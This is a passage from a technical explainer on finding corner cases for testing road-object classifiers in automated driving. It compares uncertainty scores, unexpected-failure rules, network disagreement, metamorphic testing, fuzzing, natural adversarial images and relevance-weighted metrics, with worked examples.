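Sensitivity worked much better. The same small network mispredicted 81.8% of the images in the top 5%, compared with 61.8% for the best rival method. But the candidate pool contained many artificially altered images, and even random selection found a mistake in about one image in five. Mistakes should be much rarer in a fleet's recordings, so the share of useful images would probably be lower. The method has to run the network at least twice for each image, although this is still much cheaper than labelling.

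### How the six images would rank

The rankings now depend on the particular network, so two classifiers tested on the same pool can produce different lists. For the road-object classifier, the likely results are:

| Image | Uncertainty | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in snow at night | Probably high | High if training had few such nights |
| Person in an inflatable costume | High if the network hesitates | Probably high |
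| Grey frame | Unpredictable | High, unless training included similar frames |
| Van classified as "clear road" | Very low | Depends on the layer |
| Balloon above an empty road | Probably low | Probably low |
| Cyclist with the wrong label | Low | Low |

The pedestrian in the snow is a good candidate under both scores, but the uncertainty score could miss the most dangerous outcome. If the pedestrian is so faint that the network detects only a dark road, it may output "clear road" with high confidence. The surprise score is then more likely to find the image, provided that the snow makes the image's activation vector unlike those of ordinary empty roads.

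The costume may rank lower here than among the outliers. If the network easily recognises the person as a pedestrian, low scores are appropriate, because a strange appearance alone doesn't make an image a useful test of this network. Low scores are also appropriate for the balloon. It is small and high in the picture, so it will probably have little effect on the softmax values or the activation vector, and "clear road" is a sensible answer.

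Softmax may assign the grey frame to any class, with high or low confidence. Surprise is a better way to find the frame, but it could miss it if the training data contains a similar frame that the network puts in the same class, because the distance *a* could then be close to zero. Ouyang and colleagues' third change would reduce this risk.

The van is the hardest case. Its activation vector may lie among those of "clear road" images in the last hidden layer, but in an earlier layer it may still lie among those of other vans, far from the nearest "clear road" image, which would give it a high surprise score. This is plausible because the altered images in the MNIST result looked normal only in the last hidden layer, but those images were adversarial and the van is not. A tester could also rotate or blur the picture slightly and see whether the hidden units change. If the van's vector looks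 normal in every layer, even after small changes to the picture, none of these selectors will select it.

The wrongly labelled cyclist stays near the bottom, as it did among the outliers. Kim and colleagues group the training images by the class the network predicts, which limits the effect of wrong labels in the training set. But if annotators labelled many cyclists "pedestrian", the network may learn to repeat the error, and a new cyclist classified as "pedestrian" will then look neither uncertain nor surprising.

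## Inputs on which the network does worse than expected

The parked van in the example pool may have an ordinary picture, activation vector and softmax values. The image stands out only because the network gets it wrong in conditions where the network is usually right. To find such images, testers need a way to tell that an output is wrong. They can compare the output with a correct label, a second network's output, the same network's output for a slightly altered image, or the judgement of a person watching the road.

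### A failure that nobody expected

*Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction* (Heller and Gurung, 2022) defines a corner case as an input that yields an "unexpectedly poor AI performance". Unlike EASA's definition, this one doesn't mention rare conditions. It is also narrower than Houben and colleagues' definition, which covers any input with unexpected or incorrect results.

In Heller and Gurung's data, for example, the network came equally close to missing two pedestrians. One stood in a dark, low-contrast part of the picture, and the network confused the person with vegetation. The other was well lit and clearly visible, but the network confused the person with a building. Only the second is a corner case by Heller and Gurung's definition, because anyone would expect the network to have trouble with the first.

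Their method turns such expectations into rules, over several rounds of four steps:

1. Explore. Data scientists look at failures and plot the network's scores against known properties of the images.
2. Hypothesise. They name a possible cause, such as low brightness, and write a program that measures it in every image.
3. Test. They check that the cause really affects the scores and that earlier rules don't already account for it. If it fails either check, they try another.
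4. Compile. They turn the cause into a selection rule, apply it together with all the earlier rules, and keep only the images that every rule selects. The next round starts with these.

The rules use quantile regression, which estimates the value that a fixed share of scores falls below at a given brightness, whereas ordinary regression estimates the average score. Heller and Gurung set this share at 10%. A common way to fit such a curve is to penalise errors unequally. If the curve lies above an actual score, the penalty is 0.9 times the gap, and if it lies below, the penalty is 0.1 times the gap. The total penalty is smallest when about 10% of the scores lie under the curve. The rule then selects an image if its score is below the curve at its brightness.

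This requires a score that varies continuously, and a classifier's answer is simply right or wrong. For the road-object classifier, a tester could use the softmax value of the correct class. Suppose the tester has fitted one curve for brightness and one for distance, and applies them to four pedestrians:

| Pedestrian | Value for "pedestrian" | Limit at this brightness | Limit at this distance | Selected |
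|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, 15 m away | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.60 | No |
| Well lit, 70 m away | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | No |
| Well lit, 15 m away | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Well lit, 15 m away | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | No |

The first and third pedestrians have the same score, but darkness explains the first one's score. The network also did badly on the second, but no worse than it often does at 70 metres.

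Heller and Gurung decide when to stop adding rules by measuring the information content of the combined rules, −log₂(p), where p is the share of images that pass all of them. A single rule that selects 10% of the images gives 3.32 bits. A second rule that cuts the selection from 1,000 images to 250 adds 2 bits. A third that cuts it only from 250 to 240 adds 0.06 bits and is hardly worth keeping.

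### Eight rules for missed pedestrians

Heller and Gurung tried the method on a segmentation network trained on 21,884 computer-generated frames of city traffic. They tested it on 9,897 more frames, which contained 206,767 pedestrians. They removed the many pedestrians who were too far away to matter for safety, along with faulty data such as people completely hidden behind walls, which left 58,809. Each pedestrian's score was the area inside both the true and predicted outlines, divided by the area inside either.

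Eight rounds produced eight rules:

- Three concern how much of the person the camera captures: distance, number of visible pixels, and the share of the surrounding box that the person fills.
- Two concern appearance: brightness and contrast with the background. The network did best at medium brightness.
- Three concern the surroundings: how much of the person's outline borders on another person, a vehicle or vegetation.

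The curves fitted well. Each rule selected between 9.1% and 10.2% of 46,212 pedestrians that Heller and Gurung had not used for fitting. About one in 670 pedestrians in unaltered images satisfied all eight rules. If the rules had been independent, only one in 100 million would have done so. The rules overlap because a pedestrian whom the network misses entirely scores below most of the limits.

For a ninth round, Heller and Gurung wrote a measure of colour saturation, because the remaining cases were mostly people in muted colours. The measure added almost nothing, mainly because the data contained very few people in bright clothes. They concluded that they could find no more weaknesses with this data set, although the network could have others that the data didn't cover.

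The testers then checked the rules by damaging images on purpose. They expected darkening to produce few new corner cases, because a rule already allows for brightness, and random noise to produce many. Both predictions held. Covering people with pictures of leaves produced few corner cases when the leaves were small but many when they were large, which nobody had predicted. The network also performed surprisingly well on dark images and badly on noisy ones, so the testers' expectations about which images are hard were unreliable.

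Heller and Gurung acknowledge that the method finds only what the data set contains and that it needs a lot of data. It also needs a correct label for every image, which is generated automatically for computer-generated frames but not for a fleet's recordings. A tester with real images would have to run the method on the labeled images in the pool, then search the rest for images that resemble the failures.

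### Whether to leave out expected failures

A safety test set should include cases where the network is expected to struggle, such as a pedestrian in the snow at night, as well as unexpected failures, because an accident is no less serious for being predictable. Heller and Gurung themselves say that darkness remains important for a safety argument.

Excluding expected failures makes more sense when the tester is searching for unknown causes. If 900 of 1,000 failures are dark images, someone looking through them will probably overlook the other causes. The tester already knows to check darkness, and can do so with the grid of operating conditions. The unexplained failures are more useful for discovering parameters missing from the grid. So the definition suits the part of the test set meant to find those parameters, and the tester has to fill the other part from known difficult conditions.

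The percentile can also mislead, because it compares the network only with itself. If the network misses every pedestrian on snowy nights, the limit for those conditions is zero and no image can fall below it. If the network is excellent everywhere, the rule still selects the worst 10% of images, even though it may have classified all of those images correctly. Testers can guard against both problems by setting a minimum acceptable score and by looking at the curves. Any condition where a curve drops very low needs its own measurement.

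### Two networks that disagree

Without labels, a tester can compare two networks that do the same job. If one answers "van" and the other "clear road", at least one of them is wrong. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used this idea to create test images. Their tool starts with an image that all the networks classify alike, as class c, and picks one network j at random. It then changes the image to increase

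Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the softmax value that network k gives to class c, and the sum covers all networks except j. The first two terms push network j away from the original answer while the others keep it. The last term raises the output of an inactive unit n, in order to increase neuron coverage. At each step the tool works out which change to the pixels increases the total fastest, and makes a small change in that direction.

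Suppose two networks give a picture values of 0.9 and 0.8 for "pedestrian", and the tool picks the first network. With λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term, the total is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. After some darkening, the values are 0.3 and 0.7, so the total is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the first network now gives another class a higher value than "pedestrian".

To keep the pictures plausible, Pei and colleagues allowed only certain changes, such as making the whole image lighter or darker or adding small black patches that resemble dirt on the lens. From 2,000 starting images, changes in lighting alone produced between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three steering networks. One network steered left in the original picture but right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version. Pei and colleagues point out that these totals are a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses there are, because tiny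 changes to one failing image produce many more failing images with the same cause.

A tester with a large pool of recorded images can run two networks on them and select the images where the networks disagree. This takes little effort, and the selected images are real and unaltered. The two networks have to be different enough, though. When Pei and colleagues trained two copies of a small digit classifier on data that differed by a single image, their tool found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When the data differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000, it needed 257 steps on average to find one. The larger weakness is that the comparison misses any mistake that both networks share.

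### Changes that should make no difference

Another approach needs only one network. Software testers often know how two outputs should relate even when they don't know either correct value. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing self-driving software, gives the example of a program that calculates sines, where sin(−i) must equal −sin(i) for every input i. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. For a road-object classifier, a suitable relation is that a slightly darker picture of a cyclist must still get the answer "cyclist".

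*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had done well in a public self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. It altered road images by changing their brightness or contrast, by shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring them, and by adding fog or rain. The steering angle should have stayed nearly the same, but the tool found thousands of cases where it didn't, many of which could have led to a crash.

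Some of these may not be real failures, because changing the picture can also change the correct output. Fog can be thick enough to hide a pedestrian, and a road that appears further to the left may require different steering. Testers therefore have to limit the strength of each change and decide how much the output may vary. Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem because the test can't detect them. If the network outputs "clear road" for the parked van in every version of the picture, it still satisfies the relation.

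### Driving from the network's output

*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) relies on a person to spot failures. Two people sit at steering wheels connected to the same simulated car. One drives but sees only the network's output, a picture in which each class of object has its own colour. The other sees the normal view and takes over when the situation becomes dangerous. The system then saves the last three seconds as a corner case.

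A good network would rarely cause an intervention. Kowol and colleagues cite a figure of about 67,600 km between accidents for automated vehicles. To get more interventions, they stopped training their network early, so that it recognised nearby road users but did poorly on distant ones. The instructor then intervened every 3.34 km on average. They collected 50 corner cases involving pedestrians, 1,500 frames in total, and used them to replace 1,500 frames of the original training data. For comparison, they prepared another data set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. They fully trained one network on each of the three data sets and later drove with all three networks.

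| Training data | Overlap for pedestrians, dangerous scenes | Overlap for pedestrians, ordinary scenes | Mean distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.460 | 0.494 | 7.7 km |
| More pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 | 7.5 km |
| Corner cases | 0.568 | 0.538 | 13.8 km |

Most of the improvement in dangerous scenes came from having more pedestrians in the data. The corner cases added a little more improvement in those scenes, but in ordinary scenes they did slightly worse than extra pedestrians. The longer distance between interventions is more encouraging, but it is based on only 11 to 21 interventions per network and the same two drivers.

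The method's main attraction is that the instructor reacts to danger, intervening when the network overlooks a pedestrian on the road but not when it mislabels a distant tree. But the drivers learned to ignore objects that flickered briefly into view, and the form for recording interventions had an option for "boredom". All the original driving scenes were in daylight without rain or fog. Nobody could steer using a classifier that returns one word per image, so a tester would need a network that also shows where things are.

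### Spreading the changes over many images

DeepXplore and DeepTest both create new images from old ones, and fuzzers do this on a large scale. A fuzzer takes an image that the network classifies correctly, changes it, and runs the network on the changed image. If the answer is wrong, the fuzzer saves the image as a failure. If the answer is still right but the image increases some measure of coverage, the fuzzer queues it for further changes. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

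*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) tested which of these choices matter. It tried every combination of seven coverage measures, three ways of picking the next image and four sets of small images, 84 in all. The images included German traffic signs, and the changes made to the images included fog, rain and blur.

The choice of coverage measure made little difference to the results but greatly affected the running time. The fastest measure, based on distances from the centre of each class, took about two hours per run on average. The slowest, k-multisection coverage, took more than two days.

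How the fuzzer picked images mattered much more. TensorFuzz, an older fuzzer, is more likely to pick images it has recently changed, and only 7% of the starting images led to a failure. With DeepHunter, which becomes less likely to pick an image the more often it has changed it, 65% did. Vekariya and colleagues limited each starting image to 100 changes, which raised the share to 78%. The gain over DeepHunter varied and was almost zero on photographs of house numbers.

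Variety also mattered when Vekariya and colleagues retrained the networks on the failures. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, retraining on TensorFuzz's failures improved accuracy on other failures by 24 percentage points but reduced accuracy on ordinary test images by 43 points. With the limit of 100 changes, the improvement on other failures rose to 84 points, and accuracy on ordinary images improved slightly. None of these results measures how many different weaknesses the fuzzers found. The share of productive starting images is only a rough substitute, and Vekariya and colleagues leave sorting failures by cause to later work.

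A camera recorded each selected case, so the situation can occur, and the pool gives some idea of how often. A generated case has no natural frequency, and it may contain traces of editing that no camera would produce. The network may be reacting to those traces. But a generated case takes little effort to make, and it keeps the original's label as long as the object is still recognisable. Testers can sensibly use generated failures to decide what to look for, such as signs in fog, and then find or record real examples.

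### Filtering photographs against one network

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that a large enough pool of unedited images contains many that classifiers get wrong. Their test set, ImageNet-A, is for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection and covers 200 of its 1,000 classes. They avoided easily confused classes so that mistakes would be serious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

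Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs from sites where users had labelled or tagged them, and ran two versions of a common network, ResNet-50, on ten crops of each. They removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a softmax value above 0.15. To keep the mistakes varied, they kept at most 15 examples of each confusion between two classes. Finally, people picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. The number of dragonfly photographs fell from 81,413 to 8,925 after the networks' filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after human selection. The final set has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

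The failures followed patterns. Networks associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted class changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Selecting test images by one network's mistakes biases the comparison against that network. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 1,000 of 10,000 images, and 500 of these are the same. If a tester keeps only A's mistakes, A scores 0% on them and B scores 50%. If the tester keeps only B's mistakes, the result is reversed. Both networks are equally accurate on the full 10,000 images, so the ranking depends only on which one was used to filter them. For the same reason, a retrained version of A will probably score better on A's old mistakes even if it makes as many new ones elsewhere.

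How serious this is depends on how far failures carry over to other networks. In the case of ImageNet-A they carried over remarkably well. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of normal photographs from these 200 classes right, but they did very badly on the filtered ones:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, an older and weaker design | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained again from scratch | 2.2% |
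| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with ten times more training data | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152, a modified design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

The second row shows that these failures weren't accidents of a single training run. The results also show a weakness of comparing two networks, because both may give the same wrong answer for an image that nearly every network gets wrong.

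But the advantage fades in the later rows, as designs changed. These scores date from 2021 or earlier, and newer networks do far better. Google's CoCa, which was trained on billions of images, reached about 90% in 2022, the same as the estimate for people. Within three years, a set that nearly every network had failed was no longer difficult for the best ones.

Evidence from altered images is more mixed. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes image filters that researchers tuned to fool one of three networks and then tried on the other two. Filters tuned on VGG were 96% to 102% as successful on the other networks, while weaker filters tuned on a ResNet were only about half as successful. Houben and colleagues also warn that some corner cases are specific to a network's design, so what testers learn from one network may not apply to another.

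A safety test of a single classifier can reasonably use images that this classifier gets wrong, because the aim is to find its weaknesses. The tester then has to repeat the selection after every retraining and can't use the old set to show that the new version is safer. A comparison of several classifiers is fairer if the tester selects images with a network outside the comparison, or includes the failures of every candidate.

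### The parked van and the other five images

The parked van is the kind of image these methods were designed to find. It is well lit and close, yet its softmax value for "van" is at most 0.01, far below every limit that Heller and Gurung's rules would set. Applying those rules requires a label, which nobody will have bought for such an ordinary picture unless it happened to be in a random sample. A second network needs no label and will probably classify the image as "van", so looking for disagreement between the two networks is the most practical way to find it.

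Heller and Gurung's selection excludes the pedestrian in the snow if the network does badly on all such nights, so that case has to enter the test set by another route. The selection includes the person in the inflatable costume if the network misses them, since the light and distance don't explain the miss. If the network recognises them, there is no failure to find, and the same is true of the balloon as long as the network answers "clear road".

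The grey frame has no correct class, so the network can't do worse than expected on it. Two networks may well disagree about it, but it is more useful to check whether the classifier is confident. Hendrycks and colleagues did this when they built a companion set, ImageNet-O. It contains 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence even though they show things outside the network's classes.

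The mislabeled cyclist is a problem here for the first time. The picture is clear, but its label is "pedestrian" and the network gives that class a tiny value, so the image looks like a severe and inexplicable failure. Any method that relies on labels will rank it beside the van. Methods that compare two networks, or two versions of a picture, do not use the label, so they do not flag it.

Such false failures can make up a large part of the selection. Suppose a tester has 100,000 labelled images, of which 3.3% are mislabelled, as in popular benchmarks, and the network is right about 95% of the time. It then misclassifies about 4,800 correctly labelled images, and correctly classifies about 3,100 mislabelled ones, which also appear to be failures. Nearly 40% of the apparent failures are therefore annotation errors. This share rises as the network improves, to about 77% at 99% accuracy.

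Someone has to check the label of every apparent failure before it counts against the network. A second network can help sort these failures, because if both networks give the same answer and the label differs, the label is probably wrong. The two networks may also share a mistake, as with many photographs in ImageNet-A, so a person has to look at the image and make the final decision.

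## Which rare inputs matter for safety

After a person confirms that the network's answer is wrong, the tester still doesn't know whether the mistake could hurt anyone. Suppose the road-object classifier labels the balloon high above the empty road "traffic sign" instead of "clear road". The image is rare in the pool and its activation vector may be unlike those of the training data, but the mistake is harmless because the car drives on either way. If the answer were "pedestrian", the car might brake hard with a truck close behind it.

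Many mistakes are closer to the harmless kind. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, examined the errors of three object detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another collection of driving data. For each object that a system missed, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the car approaches a stationary object at speed v from a distance R, and starts braking after t seconds, the required deceleration is

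a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

A car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) with a delay of 0.3 seconds must brake moderately, at 2.1 m/s², to stop for an object 50 metres ahead. For an object 20 metres ahead, it must make an emergency stop at 6.2 m/s². For phantoms (detected objects that don't exist), Kaul and colleagues calculated how much speed the car would lose by braking. They called an error critical if it required braking of at least 4 m/s² or slowed the car by at least 2.5 m/s. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below both thresholds, so a tester who collects 1,000 failures without considering their consequences may have several hundred that hardly matter.

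### A relevant object in a relevant location

Bolte and colleagues, whose video method scores surprise by predicting the next frame, made relevance part of their definition. They call a situation a corner case if it contains a "non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". All three conditions have to hold, and each one excludes situations that meet the other two:

- **The object must be relevant.** A newspaper that the wind blows across the lane is unpredictable and directly in front of the car, but the car can drive over it.
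- **The location must be relevant.** A pedestrian who runs back and forth far from the car's path is unpredictable and vulnerable, but the car won't come near them. The balloon also fails this condition.
- **The situation must be unpredictable.** A pedestrian on a zebra crossing who walks at a steady pace is a relevant object in a relevant location. Bolte and colleagues exclude such cases because they expect a driving system to respond properly to anything it can predict.

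The third condition, "non-predictable", is the weakest when the system under test is a classifier. A parked van is predictable because it stays where it is, so the definition excludes it. But if the van blocks the lane and the classifier outputs "clear road", the car may hit it. For a classifier, "likely to be misclassified" would be a better condition. The definition also excludes the grey frame because it contains no object, although a car whose camera can't capture the road is clearly in danger.

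A tester usually can't tell from the image alone whether an object's location matters for safety. A cyclist on the left of the picture matters much more if the car is about to turn left than if it is going straight. The tester therefore also needs the car's speed, its planned path and its distance from the object at the moment the image was recorded. Images collected from the internet don't come with this information.

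### From faulty pixels to dangerous sequences

In 2020, Breitenstein and colleagues sorted corner cases into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. They ordered the levels by how complex they expected detection to be, from single pixels to sequences of images. In 2021, *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* added detailed examples so that developers could record such situations.

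*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the scheme to radar and to lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It groups the levels into layers. A sensor layer replaces the pixel level and separates broken hardware from physical effects such as glare. A new method layer covers errors from the network itself.

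| Layer | Level | Example | Can testers use it for a single-image classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | A camera has dead pixels after a fall | Yes, if the object is still recognisable |
| Sensor | Physical | The setting sun blinds the camera | Yes, if the object is still recognisable |
| Content | Domain | A car from continental Europe reaches Britain, where traffic keeps left | Yes |
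| Content | Object | A bear stands in a residential street | Only if one of the classes fits |
| Content | Scene | A car is parked on the pavement, or a demonstration fills the street | Partly |
| Temporal | Scenario | A person steps onto the road from behind a construction trailer | No, only on separate frames |
| Method | Several | The network confuses two classes because of its design | Yes, by running the network |

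At the object level, a person on crutches has a correct label, "pedestrian", but a bear may not have one, so the tester can check only whether the classifier gives a low softmax value or wrongly answers "clear road". At the scene level, a car on the pavement is a useful test because its label doesn't change. If the network recognises cars only on a road, this image will reveal it. A demonstration of 500 people is less useful, because a classifier that returns one word can answer "pedestrian" but can't report how many there are.

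Testing a classifier on single frames cannot cover scenario-level corner cases, because the danger comes from the order of events. Suppose a person appears from behind a trailer. In the frame before, the trailer hides them completely, and "clear road" may be the right answer. A tester can include the next frame to check whether the classifier recognizes the person, but only a test of the whole vehicle can show whether it should have slowed down beside the trailer.

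Heidecker et al. (2024) later divided the method layer into three levels. The input level covers problems in the data, such as wrong labels or classes with few examples. The model level covers errors caused by the network's architecture or by gaps in what it has learned. The deployment level covers mismatches between specified and actual operating conditions. These levels overlap with the other layers. For example, a snowy street can be both a domain-level case and, if the network's developers never planned for snow, a deployment-level case.

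The levels help a tester vary the test set, but they don't rank cases by danger. The scheme's "novel" scenarios are harmless by definition, such as a car reaching a railway crossing for the first time, with the gates open and no train coming. A test set with equal numbers of images from every level could still consist mainly of harmless ones.

### Multiplying each mistake by its weight

Heidecker et al. add relevance to the loss, the number that measures how wrong an answer is. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. They multiply it by a weight before averaging:

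expected relevance-weighted loss = E[w(x, y, c) · l(h(x), y)]

Here x is the image, y is its correct class and h(x) is the network's output. The loss is l, and E is the average over all images, each counted as often as it occurs. The weight w can depend on the image, the correct class and the context c, which includes anything else that affects how much the image matters, such as the distance to the object.

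Suppose the classifier often labels a distant van as a truck, which has little effect on how the car drives. Much less often, it outputs "clear road" when a pedestrian is close ahead. The tester gives the first mistake a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 1,000.

| Mistake | Share of images | Contribution to ordinary loss | Weight | Contribution to weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant van called "truck" | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
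| Near pedestrian called "clear road" | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Under the ordinary loss, confusing vans and trucks matters a hundred times more than missing the pedestrian. With the weights, missing the pedestrian matters ten times more. Any weight below 100 would have left the order unchanged.

To decide whether a single image is a corner case, Heidecker et al. compare its weighted loss with a threshold τ, which the tester chooses. For a classifier, the condition is

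min over ŷ of Σ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y|x) > τ,

where ŷ is a possible answer, p(y|x) is the probability that the correct class is y, and the sum covers all the classes. (The published formula has "arg min", which would return a class, but the accompanying text makes clear that τ applies to the minimum value.) An image is therefore a corner case if even the best available answer has a high expected cost.

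For example, one image might show a distant vehicle that is equally likely to be a van or a truck. Either answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, so with a weight of 1 the score is 0.5. A second image might show a faint shape close ahead that has a 3% chance of being a pedestrian and is otherwise empty road. Without weights, the best answer is "clear road" and the score is 0.03. If missing a near pedestrian has a weight of 1,000, "clear road" has an expected loss of 30, while "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.97, the chance of braking unnecessarily. The best answer is then "pedestrian" and the score is 0.97. With a threshold of 0.7, only the second image is a corner case.

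Taking the minimum also keeps the definition from including every picture of a pedestrian. If someone is clearly visible and the probability of a pedestrian is 99%, the answer "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.01.

Nobody knows p(y|x), so a tester without labels has to use the softmax values, which makes confident mistakes a problem again. Suppose the network gives the parked van 0.99 for "clear road" and 0.01 for "van", and a near van has a weight of 1,000. The image scores 0.99, which is high enough for selection, but so does a truly empty road with the same softmax values, and the pool contains far more empty roads than overlooked vans. The tester needs a label to tell the two apart, so relevance weights are most useful for ranking failures that someone has already confirmed.

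Heidecker et al. stress that the softmax values must be calibrated, so that answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. A common method is to divide the raw scores by a constant, chosen on validation data, before applying softmax. They add that this calibration is useless if operating conditions differ from those in the validation data. This seriously limits its use for rare inputs, which the validation data barely cover. They demonstrate the definition on an artificial two-class problem and leave a trial on real images to later work.

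Heidecker et al. also intend their definition for improving the network rather than testing its safety. Under this definition, an image stops being a corner case once training the network on more examples of its kind would no longer improve it. A safety tester should keep such an image, because a later version of the network may fail on it again.

### A score that penalises dangerous pixels

Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, applied weights to the usual overlap score for segmentation networks, which divides the number of correct pixels in a class by the number in either the true or the predicted area. This treats a wrong pixel on a distant tree like a wrong pixel on a child in front of the car. The new score multiplies each wrong pixel i by a weight w(i):

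weighted score = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of w(i) over the wrong pixels)

Suppose two networks each classify 600 pixels correctly and 400 incorrectly, so both have an unweighted score of 0.60. The first network's errors are in distant bushes, where each wrong pixel has a weight of 0.5. The second's are on a nearby pedestrian, where each has a weight of 2. With these weights, the first network's score rises to 600/800 = 0.75, and the second's falls to 600/1,400 = 0.43.

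Five criteria determine the weight of a pixel:

- how many pixels in the surrounding area show pedestrians or riders
- how uncertain the network is, measured as one minus the highest softmax value
- how rarely the predicted class appears in that part of the picture in the training data
- how soon the car would reach the object, estimated from its distance and an assumed speed of 50 km/h
- how serious the confusion is, based on the monetary cost of the accidents it could cause; mistaking a person for road costs the most

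Breitenstein and colleagues scale each criterion from 0 to 2, with 0.5 as the neutral value, and combine them so that a pixel with five neutral values has a weight of 1. They tested one network on the Cityscapes street scenes. On the ordinary validation images, the weights hardly changed its score, from 80.23% to 80.35%. On a small set of corner cases that they picked by hand, the score fell from 74.12% to 72.33%. They also broke the results down by level:

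| Type of corner case | Change in percentage points | Ordinary score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | −5.08 | 54.06% | 48.98% |
| Scene, unusual number of objects | −2.30 | 78.01% | 75.71% |
| Scene, unusual place | −1.29 | 76.21% | 74.92% |
| Hardware | −0.50 | 79.48% | 78.98% |
| Object | +0.34 | 80.12% | 80.46% |
| Physical | +0.80 | 78.34% | 79.14% |

A lower score with the weights means that the network's mistakes were mostly in places with high weights. This was clearest for changes of domain. The physical cases, such as overexposure, scored better with the weights, so the mistakes there were mostly minor. But each row is based on only three images, and a different choice of images could easily reverse the smaller differences.

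The benefit is clearer in a staged example, in which Breitenstein and colleagues took the network's output for one image and relabeled part of a person as "road". The ordinary score was 60.67%, close to the single-image average of 61.47%, so it would not have alarmed a tester. The weighted score was lower, at 56.03%.

The second criterion is questionable for a safety test because it gives a wrong pixel less weight when the network is confident, even though the car's other systems are least likely to correct a confident mistake.

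The experiment tested only one network, so it can't show whether relevance changes the ranking of several. Kaul and colleagues found that it can. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, 36,239 compared with 40,172. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and would have slowed the car more in total, by 60,242 m/s compared with 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint. On Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT did better by both measures. A third system, BEVFusion, had by far the fewest phantom cars on nuScenes, but the cars it missed required the most braking in total. A tester who worries about collisions could therefore prefer a different system from one who worries about needless braking.

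### Who decides what is relevant

The main objection to weights is that experts may give a low weight to cases they did not think of, such as the lost cargo that Bolte and colleagues' detector ignores. The segmentation score has a similar problem because it assumes a speed of 50 km/h. From that speed and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, Breitenstein and colleagues calculate a critical distance of up to 60 metres. A car on a motorway at 130 km/h travels 90 metres in 2.5 seconds, so it would reach an obstacle 60 metres away before it began to brake. A tester who reused these weights for motorway images would give too little weight to some of the most dangerous mistakes.

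Small technical choices can matter as much as expert opinion. Kaul and colleagues first check whether a collision is possible. One version of the check, which allows for any plausible braking, acceleration or swerving, counted 2,946 missed objects as critical. A stricter version, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, counted 47. Neither version uses lane information, and with the looser one, about 90% of the supposedly critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the test car's path, often on the other side of the road. The stricter version may leave out a vehicle that is about to swerve. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding candidates, not for certifying safety. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes into one safety score, which found critical errors in the DeepAccident data that ordinary measures missed.

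Schmidt and colleagues object that relevance weights are ambiguous and depend on the model, so they define corner cases by the density of the training data alone. This avoids the experts' blind spots, but it includes rare objects such as balloons and newspapers whether or not they matter for safety. It also still involves a judgement about relevance, because it gives equally rare inputs equal weight. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out a similar problem in *What Should AI See?*: a classifier that returns the class with the highest softmax value treats all mistakes as equally bad. If it gives 51% to "road" and 49% to "human", it returns "road", which few people would accept as a neutral choice.

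Chan and colleagues asked the public to set the weights instead. In an online survey, 520 people rated how serious it would be to mistake a marked object for something else, on a scale from 1 (as bad as confusing a car with a bus) to 1,000,000 (fatal). The survey randomly assigned them to answer as a passenger of the self-driving car or as someone outside it. Mistaking a human for drivable road received an average weight of about 55,000 from people answering as passengers and 320,000 from those answering as someone outside. Women weighted this mistake about eleven times as high as men did. Differences by role and by gender were both statistically significant overall, so the weights depend on who answers and which role the survey gives them.

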